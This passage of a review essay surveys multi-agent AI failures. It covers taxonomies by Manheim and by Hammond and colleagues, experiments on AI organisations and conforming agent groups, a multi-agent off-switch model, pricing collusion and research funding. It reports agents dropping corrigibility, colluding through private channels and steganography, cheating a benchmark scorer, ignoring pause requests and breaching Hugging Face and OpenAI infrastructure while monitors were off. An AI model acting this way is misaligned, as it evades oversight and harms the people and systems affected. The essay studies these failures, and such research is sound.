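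Shen and colleagues state that simple measures based on review do not close the gap, but they report no figures for this. Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the software organisations already had reviewers, which tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run, a reviewer approved another agent's proposal for a strategy that maximised misinformation, although the reviewer had built a more balanced ranking itself.

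### Differences between models

A better-aligned model sometimes closes the gap between an organisation's ethics score and a single agent's. The table shows the difference between the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

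With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared for the proposals and for sepsis treatment. In the news task, the newer model raised the scores of single agents and organisations by about 0.21 each, so the gap did not change. The organisations' advantage in business scores followed the same pattern.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models mostly did not. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored about as low on ethics as organisations did, so there was little good behaviour to lose. With GPT-5 mini, the agents often failed to send emails in the right format, which made the organisations worse at business too. OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT models with a rubric based on OpenAI's published specification. This again showed a gap in only some scenarios.

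The study shows that a model that behaves well on its own can still behave badly in a team. However, all five models date from 2025, and the one direct comparison between an older and a newer version suggests improvement, so the study gives little idea of how much worse current models behave in a team than alone.

These organisations also may not have failed in Manheim's sense, which requires an agent to harm its own outcome. The bank got the more profitable plan it asked for, so if the goal is to satisfy the bank, the organisation did better than the single agent. It failed only if the goal includes the developer's principles, as it does for Anthropic.

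### Groups that conform

Agents can also lead each other to abandon a position without any division of labour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents choose between two opinions. At each step, one agent, chosen at random, saw a list of the others' current opinions and stated which one it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier steps, and the list didn't include reasons.

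De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, with topics ranging from immigration to cats and dogs. In almost all cases, the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours the first opinion.

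When β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group (m = 0) picks the favoured opinion 60% of the time. The group therefore tends to drift towards that opinion until about 99% of agents hold it.

Suppose 96.5% of the group start with the disfavoured opinion, so that m is −0.93. An agent then picks the favoured opinion only 3.5% of the time. This is just enough to maintain the 3.5% who already hold it, so the group stays where it is. The group tends to recover if fewer than about 60% of agents start with the disfavoured opinion, and tends to get stuck if more do.

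A strong enough leaning removes this trap. It exists only while h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 for β = 2. At that value, an agent in an evenly split group would pick the favoured opinion about 74% of the time. More conformist agents need a much stronger leaning. With β = 4 and h = 0.5, an agent in an evenly split group picks the favoured opinion 98% of the time, which would look reassuring in a test. Yet a group of such agents can still get stuck with 97% holding the other opinion.

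For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. It correctly predicted which pairs would leave the groups stuck there and which would let them recover.

Temporarily adding agents to a group can have a lasting effect on its opinion. On a question about gender, adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion changed the opinion of a group of 50 Gemma agents, which kept the new opinion after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents changed the group's opinion only while they were there.

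In this study, "aligned" means only that an agent follows its model's own leaning, which need not be right, and there is no right answer to a choice between cats and dogs. The agents had no arguments to weigh, and De Marzo and colleagues switched off or minimised the reasoning of the commercial models. Following the majority can be sensible for an agent that has no other information. The study is good evidence that tests of one agent do not predict what a group will settle on. It is weaker evidence that well-aligned agents would talk each other into something harmful, because the agents in the study did not talk to each other.

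### Agents that stop waiting for permission

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an agent that is unsure whether its plan would help or harm. If it expects its overseer to know better, it does best to ask first. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond found that two agents that would each ask when alone may both stop asking when together.

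The overseer in their model knows what a plan is worth but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Suppose an agent's beliefs about its plan follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It will wait for approval as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2b)

where b measures how error-prone the overseer is. With σ = 1 and b = 1, an overseer approves a plan worth 1 about 73% of the time, and the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ is higher, the agent does better to go ahead, because the overseer is too likely to block a good plan.

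In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, under the same manager. Both want the firm to profit, but each expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, and the firm's profit is the average of the two results, weighted by budget share. With the other agent switched off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The table shows what they expect when both are active, with agent 1's figure first. It omits switching off, which is never better for either agent.

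| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 and agent 2 expects 0.40. But agent 1 can get 0.41 by launching, since this prevents the manager from running only the other campaign. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. By their own estimates, agent 1 ends up with −0.10 and agent 2 with 0.10, so both do worse than if they had both waited.

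Each agent's 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5, so both were barely corrigible to begin with. The failure also depends on the manager's mistakes. If she always chose the best option, giving her more options could never hurt, and neither agent would have a reason to go ahead without her. The agents also cannot talk to each other, although comparing their evidence on the two campaigns might well settle the matter.

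Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of two plans together is the sum of their separate values, agents that wait when alone also wait in a group of any size. The other agents' actions then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so they don't affect its choice. They call this case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the result. For example, if running both plans brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own plan expects it to add 0.55 when the other agent acts. That is above the limit, so the agent stops waiting. An agent that expects 0.3 would reach only 0.45 and still wait. The result is therefore fragile mainly for agents already close to the limit.

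An earlier version of the off-switch paper has an example in which the agents answer to different people. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can act immediately or wait for approval. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the result depends on what each system expects the other to do. Each does better to wait if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of waiting. If their developers assume the worst about the other side, both systems act.

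### What a fully aligned agent could do

None of this evidence comes from agents known to be fully aligned. Großmann (2026) makes this point about the experiments on conformity and on AI organisations in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, but still argues that alignment does not carry over from individuals to groups. Agrawal's agents are corrigible only in the sense that they would wait if the other agent were switched off.

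A defender of individual alignment could reply that a fully aligned agent would take the other agents' behaviour into account. If it were asked for financial projections, it would find out what they were for. It would notice that a majority had given no reasons, and it would not interfere with the off switch even if it expected the overseer to make a mistake. On this view, the failures only show that the agents were not aligned enough, and the improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 gives the view some support.

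Aligning each agent is enough by definition if every bad group outcome counts as proof that some agent was misaligned. Großmann compares this to judging negligence with hindsight, whereas courts are supposed to ask what a person could have known at the time. The standard for alignment has to be set before the outcome is known. Shen and colleagues used a published constitution as their standard, and the same model did much better by it alone than in an organisation.

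Even with the standard fixed, well-intentioned agents can lack information they need. In the game with the cat and the dog, Alice and Bob have identical goals, but even ideal players lose half the possible points because they have no agreed code. Agents that all care about a shared system can likewise push it over a threshold that none of them knows about. A well-meaning agent will look for the missing facts and honestly pass on what it knows, but this does not guarantee success, as shown by the honest agents that used 162 messages on one meeting.

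Großmann concludes that alignment has to be established again at each level, from single agents to groups to society. That seems too strong for groups of agents, since good behaviour carried over when Agrawal's payoffs simply added up, and very nearly did in two of the three settings with Opus 4.5. But a developer who has tested only single agents cannot tell whether it will carry over in a given case.

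The two cars are a harder case for the defender, because they have the information they need and are loyal to their passengers. One of them would have to take the beach road for a stranger's sake, and by Sourbut's measure, a car that wanted to do so would be less aligned with its own passenger. The passengers might well prefer that the cars take turns, since each would then average 4 instead of 3. But neither car can arrange that alone, and agents that are good at making such arrangements may also make unwelcome ones, as the OpenAI agents did on their hidden message board.

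## What the five modes leave out, and other classifications

The OpenAI agents on the hidden message board cooperated when they should have worked separately. None of the five modes covers this, yet Manheim calls his list "conceptually complete, but limited in at least three ways". Each limit excludes a kind of failure.

### The three exclusions

Manheim's examples mostly involve one opponent and one victim, or several agents that mean no harm. He leaves out agents that manipulate others indirectly and groups that coordinate to manipulate a system. Suppose a restaurant owner's fake reviews convince a food blogger, who then unknowingly misleads her readers by recommending the restaurant. Or suppose ten owners each post four fake reviews for each of the other nine restaurants. Every restaurant gets 36 fake reviews, and a site that checks for owners reviewing their own restaurants detects none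 of them.

Each fake review is still input spoofing, so these cases mainly add detail about how opponents organise or reach a victim. Manheim accepts that more specific classes of failure may matter when more agents are involved.

He also excludes factors that make metric failures worse, such as data that confirm a system's own mistakes. His example, from the writer Cathy O'Neil, is a program that predicts crime. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and each patrol records one offence a day wherever it goes. The program starts with 60 patrols in one district and 40 in the other, then assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime. The patrols record 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second, so the program keeps the same split, and each day's data seem to confirm it.

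This can happen without another agent. When several learners affect each other's data, as the two navigation apps did, the result already counts as accidental steering, so the exclusion leaves out fewer cases than it seems to. Manheim suspects that systems trained by playing against themselves are especially prone to reinforcing their own errors. KataGo's weakness against the ring attack, which researchers found three years later, is consistent with this suspicion.

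The last exclusion covers failures that do not directly involve overoptimising a metric, such as bias learned from training data or a system that never tries to be fair. Applied strictly, it would also remove part of two modes on the list, coordination failure and goal co-option. Two drivers who pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance fail to coordinate, but neither has overoptimised a metric. Similarly, a booking app has not overoptimised anything when somebody co-opts its goal by altering its request on the way to the restaurant.

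Some accidents also don't fit clearly into any of the five modes. The three modes with an opponent differ in what the opponent exploits: the victim's criterion, its evidence, or the systems it depends on. The two modes without an opponent aren't divided this way. If an agent frees disk space by deleting the file that holds another agent's settings, the other agent loses its objective, just as it would if someone had hacked it. This could count as a coordination failure only if that mode includes every accident between agents with compatible goals.

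A larger gap is the case of agents that understand each other perfectly and still do badly, like the ten skippers. Manheim's list may well cover most ways other agents can surprise an agent, but he gives no argument that it covers every way they can make an agent fail.

### Whether three of the modes are one

Rohin Shah thought the modes overlapped. Input spoofing and goal co-option seemed to him to be special cases of adversarial misalignment. He considered that mode a special case of the principal-agent problem, in which one person relies on another whose interests differ and whose actions are hard to check. He compared coordination failure to a large prisoner's dilemma. Only accidental steering was new to him, and he suspected that somebody had already studied it.

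Shah is largely right about spoofing. A restaurant owner who posts fake reviews because visitors sort by rating is exploiting a metric he knows, as in adversarial misalignment. Goal co-option fits that category less well, because someone who alters a booking request does not need to know how the app chose the restaurant.

Even where the modes overlap, distinguishing them helps people choose a fix. A health department whose surgeons turn away the sickest patients needs a better measure of surgical performance, while a review site with fake reviews can keep its measure and check who is posting.

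The comparisons with older problems fit only some of the cases. The principal-agent problem fits the surgeons but not the opponent at Go, because nobody relies on an opponent. Research groups bidding for a fund face something like a prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't describe the driver who pulls over to the wrong side, since the driver gains nothing by it.

Manheim's reply discussed the links to other fields but did not address the overlap. He mentioned research on managing shared resources, on negotiation and mediation, and on evolution. He thought a separate paper on which links were useful might save others from pursuing unproductive ones, but he worried about the size of the project and doubted its value for applied work. Shah suggested citing about 20 review articles, because anyone building on the list would otherwise have to search the literature or risk repeating existing work.

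### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives match.

In miscoordination, agents with identical objectives fail to cooperate. Two teammates who win or lose together have identical objectives, but two runners who each want first place do not. This distinction resolves an ambiguity in Manheim's model of "unnecessary" contention. Ten research groups are in conflict if each wants the money for itself, but they can only miscoordinate if they all want a vaccine, no matter who finds it.

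Conflict occurs when agents' objectives differ but overlap, and the agents reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing, as well as the two agents that both push and get 1 each when they could have had 99.

The two self-driving cars are a borderline case. Sending one along the beach road leaves that car worse off, so on a single trip the crowded motorway is not a conflict by this definition. Over many trips, both cars would gain by taking turns on the beach road, so staying on the motorway every time is a conflict.

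Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, such as between sellers in a market or between an AI system and another that is supposed to catch its mistakes. One example Hammond and colleagues discuss is steganography, in which agents hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because both come from the agents' goals. The evidence on miscoordination is mixed so far, since two small models played the game with the cat and the dog more safely than GPT-5.2 did.

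Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can contribute to the three failure modes, largely regardless of the agents' incentives. The last column gives a case that fits each factor.

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things or deceive each other | Four agents choose the wrong flat because only one knows about a planned demolition |
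| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the whole group | A few widely read assistants spread a planted instruction to many others |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | Business training makes a vending agent less honest |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other cause runaway or unpredictable changes | Two programs drive the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million |
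| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | A vending agent sells below the minimum price it proposed |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Harmless-looking subtasks add up to an espionage campaign |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new attacks and weaknesses | An agent that reads public messages passes orders to one with wider powers |

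Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the factors are exhaustive or separate. They call Manheim's paper the closest to their own, but say that not every factor fits neatly under overoptimisation. In the choice of flat, for example, the agents chose badly because they lacked a fact, and trying less hard would not have supplied it.

The two schemes also judge failure differently. Manheim says an agent fails when it harms its own outcome, while Hammond and colleagues compare the result with what people wanted from the whole system. Based on their definitions, the schemes match up as follows.

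| Manheim's mode | Closest class in Hammond and colleagues | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Miscoordination if the agents share a goal, conflict if their goals overlap | The Flash Crash appears under two risk factors and no failure mode |
| Coordination failure | Miscoordination, or conflict if the goals only partly agree | Few cases are missing |
| Adversarial misalignment | Conflict | In Go, one player's loss is always the other's gain, so no outcome counts as conflict |
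| Input spoofing and filtering | Conflict, with information asymmetries | A trader who gains exactly what his victims lose wastes nothing |
| Goal co-option | No failure mode, only multi-agent security | The whole mode becomes a risk factor |
| No match | Conflict between agents with complete models of each other | The skippers foresee everything and still overfish |
| No match | Collusion | Colluding agents can profit, so none of them fails in Manheim's sense |

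The rows on adversarial misalignment and spoofing show that the definition of conflict is awkward, because it identifies waste, whereas a victim mostly cares about its own loss. Hammond and colleagues use conflict as the category for a study of AI agents that learn to manipulate financial markets, so they may apply the term more loosely than they define it.

Manheim's scheme is more useful to someone defending one agent, because it distinguishes attacks that need different remedies. A regulator or a company running many agents would find the other scheme more useful, because it can classify harm to people outside the group.

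### Failures that emerge from the whole system

Other researchers begin with systems whose parts all seem to work. In 2006, Mogul called for research into the nature and causes of emergent misbehaviour, which is unwanted system behaviour that is hard to predict from the system's components, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. Rushby notes in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that Mogul's examples come mostly from operating systems and networks, and involve slow or unfair service more than failure. In one example, routers that each follow their own timetable end up sending their updates at the same time.

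Rushby suspects that "emergent" often just means "not yet explained", but he describes one case worth treating separately. Engineers verify that components A and B together have one property, and that A and C together have another. When all three run together, C can affect how A and B interact, and the first property fails even though every component works correctly. The three agents in Manheim's toy model, which are harmless in pairs, behave in much the same way.

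Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace such failures to the way a designer divides up a task. The designer wants the whole system to satisfy a specification F\*, but has to give each agent i a specification of its own, Fᵢ. A failure is emergent when

F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ Fₙ is true, but F\* is false

In other words, every agent does what its own specification requires, and the system still does not do what the designer wanted.

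In one example from Altmann and colleagues, two agents on a grid must each reach a target on the far side of a narrow gap, from opposite directions. Each agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching its target. It observes only its own position and its target's. The shortest route is the right choice for either agent alone, but the two routes meet head-on in the gap. Altmann and colleagues prepared each agent separately, as different vendors would, and found that running them together caused problems for both planning programs and learning ones. Adjusting how the task was set up reduced the problems.

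In Manheim's terms this is a coordination failure, but calling it overoptimisation would not help anyone fix it, because the agents would still meet in the gap if they cared less about speed. A designer using the account by Altmann and colleagues would look at what each agent can observe and what it is rewarded for. But that account assumes a designer who intends one result for the whole system, and rival traders have no such designer. Hammond and colleagues add that neither this paper nor Mogul's focuses on advanced AI agents.

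### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic tested for collusion in a pricing game where three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

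A public record of prices can be enough to sustain collusion. Suppose each unit costs sellers 10, a hundred customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller every round, and four sellers all charge 15. Each sells 25 units and earns a profit of 125. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 wins all the customers and earns 499 that round, but the others see the lower price in the record. If they then cut their prices to 10 permanently, that seller earns nothing in later rounds. Staying at 15 is therefore more profitable if at least four rounds remain, including the current one. With eight sellers, at least eight rounds must remain, so collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group.

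By Manheim's definition, the sellers have not failed, but a customer's buying agent might have if it picks the lowest listed price and relies on competition to keep that price fair. Its opponent is a coordinated group, which is one of the cases he sets aside. He mentions collusion only in a closing remark, where he argues that his five failures can stop colluders from benefiting. This happened in the vending-machine test, where rivals undercut the sellers that kept to an agreed price.

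Hammond and colleagues have a class for the agreed price floors, but the matched prices are harder to classify. Sellers in fierce competition would also match each other to the penny, at a price close to cost. A price well above cost would distinguish collusion, but Anthropic does not give the price level for the version without a private channel. Anthropic links the matching to the tendency of similar agents to act alike, which could produce high prices without anything a court would call an agreement.

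### Agents that were supposed to work separately

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also breached parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work independently but divided the work among themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

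To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. The monitors that read agents' reasoning were also off, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 under ChatGPT's normal set-up. The incident is therefore better evidence of what cooperating agents can do than of how often deployed agents would do it.

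The motive for the attack was largely single-agent overoptimisation. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says that searching for solutions online was a main driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that the scorer also checked how they had found it. It didn't, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

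Some agents do seem to have failed in Manheim's sense, harming their own outcomes because of other agents. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group, sometimes under pressure from others, and ended up crashing or abandoning their runs. Input spoofing is not quite the right label, because the agents that recruited them believed the same mistaken theory about the scorer. The blogger's readers likewise acted on false evidence from someone who believed it.

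Anderson interprets the incident as collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms, because the agents cooperated in a setting that required independence. Emergent agency also applies, because Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a similarly capable agent working alone probably could not have. But the group also miscoordinated, with agents blocking each other's work and ignoring requests to pause.

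Not every agent colluded. OpenAI found that some left the message board after recognising the attack as unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when another posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. Classifying the group's behaviour as collusion does not explain why its members acted differently.

The breach was not emergent in Altmann and colleagues' sense, because the agents were also departing from their individual tasks. Many recognised this in their reasoning. The way the designer divided the work therefore does not fully explain the breach.

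OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Anderson warns that training against one class of failure can encourage another, since cooperative agents may collude and agents hardened against manipulation may fight. Sharing a useful discovery was a failure in this evaluation, but it is what OpenAI wants from agents it assigns to the same task.

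## Why these failures have been studied less

Researchers had predicted events like the breach by OpenAI's agents. Anderson points out that Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 about groups of agents with dangerous abilities that no single agent has. In their report, they also called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". In 2019, Manheim had made much the same complaint about AI safety research. Whether they were right depends on which research one counts.

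### What the counts show

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was mainly about multi-agent safety, while 31 were about making better use of human feedback and 19 were about interpreting what happens inside a model.

The figure of zero overstates how neglected these failures were. To find papers outside the companies' own websites, Delaney and colleagues searched for safety-related words in titles and required a first author from one of the three companies. The search missed *Melting Pot 2.0*, a DeepMind test suite for cooperation between agents, because its title does not mention safety. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, which did not describe its work as safety research.

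A broader count covers three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Of the 2,328 safety papers they accepted, 45 (1.9%) were mainly about multi-agent safety, compared with 657 on interpretability. Some topics had fewer, such as scheming and deception with 34 and control (methods that stop a misaligned model from doing damage) with nine. A language model assigned each paper a single topic based on its title and abstract, so a paper on instructions that spread between agents may have been counted under attacks or robustness.

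*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks into ten kinds of risk. Nine focus on multi-agent risks, more than on any other kind, but none of the nine tests whether one agent's error sets off failures in others. All nine run in isolated test environments and give agents a limited set of tools. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026, compared with five of the seven benchmarks on agents' memory.

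The nine benchmarks also cover a narrow range of failures. Judging by Li and colleagues' descriptions, they all deal with collusion, leaks of private information, or agents under some kind of attack. None is mainly about well-meaning agents that interfere with each other's work. The catalogue leaves out benchmarks that measure only task performance, which would exclude CooperBench, which tests pairs of coding agents. Researchers do study coordination failure, but they often treat it as a lack of skill.

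Multi-agent tests are rarest in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. On 26 August 2026, the only multi-agent tests Anderson could find in the card for Claude Opus 5 were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic ones. Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the model's capabilities in that card, so those tests measure performance more than safety.

In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The best-known incidents of this kind, at OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, both involved agents coordinating without permission. Multi-agent behaviour therefore seems to have affected Anthropic's overall risk rating when hardly any routine tests covered it.

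### Few systems, and an easier problem first

Hammond and colleagues say these failures have been studied less partly because there were few systems to study. In early 2025, groups of advanced agents were rare, and many of those in use worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. The dates of the benchmarks are consistent with this explanation, but they may only reflect general growth in agent benchmarks. Eight of the nine benchmarks on multi-agent risks date from 2025 or early 2026, as do all six on loss of control, which mostly concern single agents.

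Financial markets already had interacting programs, and trading programs contributed to a crash in 2010, nine years before Manheim's paper. The shortage of multi-agent systems can explain why nobody studied groups of language-model agents, but not why AI safety researchers took so little interest in markets.

Most multi-agent systems in use are still teams run by one person or company, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, expects agents with different owners to interact much more.

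Researchers may also have started with the easier problem. Hammond and colleagues note that making even one advanced agent safe is far from solved, and that a group is strictly more complex. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) calls the focus on single agents natural because they are "the unit of deployment and the unit of training". Developers can also correct a single model by retraining it, an option they don't have with a market.

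Starting with one agent makes sense if the solution carries over to groups, but it carried over only partly in the experiments on AI organisations. Waites points out that human institutions assume people make mistakes and have conflicting interests, and use audits and separate duties to get reliable results anyway. So the unsolved single-agent problem explains why researchers studied single agents first, but it is less convincing as a justification for doing so.

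### The idea of one dominant AI

Much early writing on AI risk was about a singleton, an AI so far ahead that it has no serious rival. Such a system's goals matter far more than its interactions with other agents. Manheim accepted the arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom that a singleton is the more important source of existential risk. He defended studying multi-agent failures because they were already happening, so sceptics could not dismiss AI safety as "premature to worry about".

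This probably explains much of why researchers whose main concern was human extinction chose the topics they did. It is a weaker explanation for AI companies, which also had commercial reasons for their choices. Training on human feedback, the subject they published on most, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more useful, as Delaney and colleagues note.

Multi-agent failures could still occur in a world with one dominant developer. Hammond and colleagues observe that a model is expensive to train but easy to copy, so its developer can spread the training cost over millions of instances. Several proposals for making AI safer also depend on interaction between agents. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. If the systems colluded, the judge would learn little. Safety researchers were relying on agents to interact as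 intended while mostly studying them one at a time.

### Nobody owns the interaction

When agents from several companies cause harm together, people may not know whom to blame, as they would if one company's agent had caused it. Delaney and colleagues argue that this weakens two of the usual reasons for a company to invest in safety, its reputation and the prospect of regulation.

Preventing these failures may also cost a company more than it would save. Suppose clashes between two companies' agents cost each company $500,000 a year, and either company could prevent them for $600,000 a year. Prevention would save the two companies a combined $400,000 a year after its cost, but a company that paid for it alone would be $100,000 a year worse off. If the same total loss were spread over ten companies, each would have only $100,000 a year to gain from prevention.

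The companies could share the cost, but testing their agents together might reveal trade secrets, and cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. Delaney and colleagues think these obstacles can be overcome. Competitors may often cooperate on matters such as technical standards, and several AI companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which exists to help them work together on safety.

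This analysis is based on incentives rather than a study of how companies made their decisions, but it fits what they have done since. Anthropic has run many experiments on groups of its own models, where it suffers the consequences of a failure and gets a better product from a fix. For agents from different companies, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) states that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone". Divided ownership seems to best explain the remaining gap, because more deployment will not remove it.

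### Results that depend on the company

The result of a multi-agent test depends on which agents took part. A laboratory with ten models can test each of them alone in ten runs, but those models can form 715 different groups of four if a group may include copies of the same model. Adding an eleventh model requires one more single-agent run and creates 286 more groups to test.

Results also depend on how the agents are connected. In one benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a team with a central coordinator. In Vending-Bench Arena, a model's final balance depends on which rivals ran the other machines. Developers could agree to test against a fixed set of opponents, but a good result would then be weak evidence of how a model behaves with others.

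Single-agent test results are also hard to compare, yet developers regularly publish them. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four single-agent benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings agree. They found a W of 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that random rankings would average with four benchmarks. Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks test different risks. But since developers test single agents even though the results are hard to compare, that difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for testing groups less. The number of combinations and the cost of running them may matter more.

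### Familiar failures under other names

Some people would say there was never much of a gap in the research. Manheim's examples come largely from other fields: overfishing from economics, momentum ignition from finance, and label flipping from computer security. The Cooperative AI Foundation traces work on its subject back to Marvin Minsky in 1986 and Bernardo Huberman in 1988. Game theory and mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested agents produce a good result, have studied conflicts between agents for even longer.

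Manheim's complaint was partly that researchers in these fields did not talk to each other. He criticised a paper by Joel Leibo, who studies how groups of AI agents learn, for discussing coordination failures without drawing on safety research. The fields are better connected now than they were in 2019. Leibo was among the 44 people who wrote Hammond and colleagues' report in 2025, as was Georgios Piliouras, who helped prove that groups of learners can become chaotic.

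Older results don't always apply to AI agents, though. Game theory's assumptions about its players are disputed, and AI agents can also do things that people and firms cannot. Delaney and colleagues mention that agents can be exact copies of each other and might show each other their code, which could make their promises easier to trust. A theory of collusion between human sellers may therefore not predict what eight copies of one model will do.

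The counter-view is therefore strongest on how the failures work, since economics can explain why ten skippers overfish. Only tests on current agents can show how often they fail and what would stop them, so the counter-view is weaker on those questions.

### Money and attention since 2025

Multi-agent safety has gained from the growth of safety research overall. The three conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 (0.3% of all accepted papers) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). If multi-agent safety had its average share of 1.9% of safety papers in 2026, it would account for about 19 of them, about twice the number of safety papers on all topics in 2019.

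On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org, announced up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, the largest sum dedicated to the subject. The money is for work on agents with different owners. Applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they want to study, and companies cannot lead a project.

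The budget would pay for only ten projects at the upper limit of $1 million, or about 33 at the $300,000 limit for smaller projects. The funders planned to notify applicants in autumn 2026, and projects last one to two years, so most results are unlikely before late 2027.

Smaller signs of interest followed. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced a memo on thresholds for governing multi-agent AI on 2 September and its first chief executive on 8 September. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), held from 6 to 8 November, covered some of the same themes as the $10 million call, including test environments and the science of agent networks.

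Some support for this research has narrowed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* no longer covers tuition or living costs, though it offers students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, plus some smaller benefits.

Anderson describes how AI companies train models to take orders from a coordinating model, and expects them to use more complex training of this kind because it helps with large tasks. Research on making teams of agents useful could therefore easily outgrow research on making them safe.

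### The five modes at the end of 2026

"Less studied" now fits some of the modes much better than others.

| Mode | Where much of the research is | Is it still less studied? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Economics, finance and learning theory | Yes, especially for language-model agents |
| Coordination failure | Game theory and tests of coding agents | Less than in 2019, but mostly as a question of performance |
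| Adversarial misalignment | Board games, poker and financial markets | Partly, since few tests let language models exploit each other |
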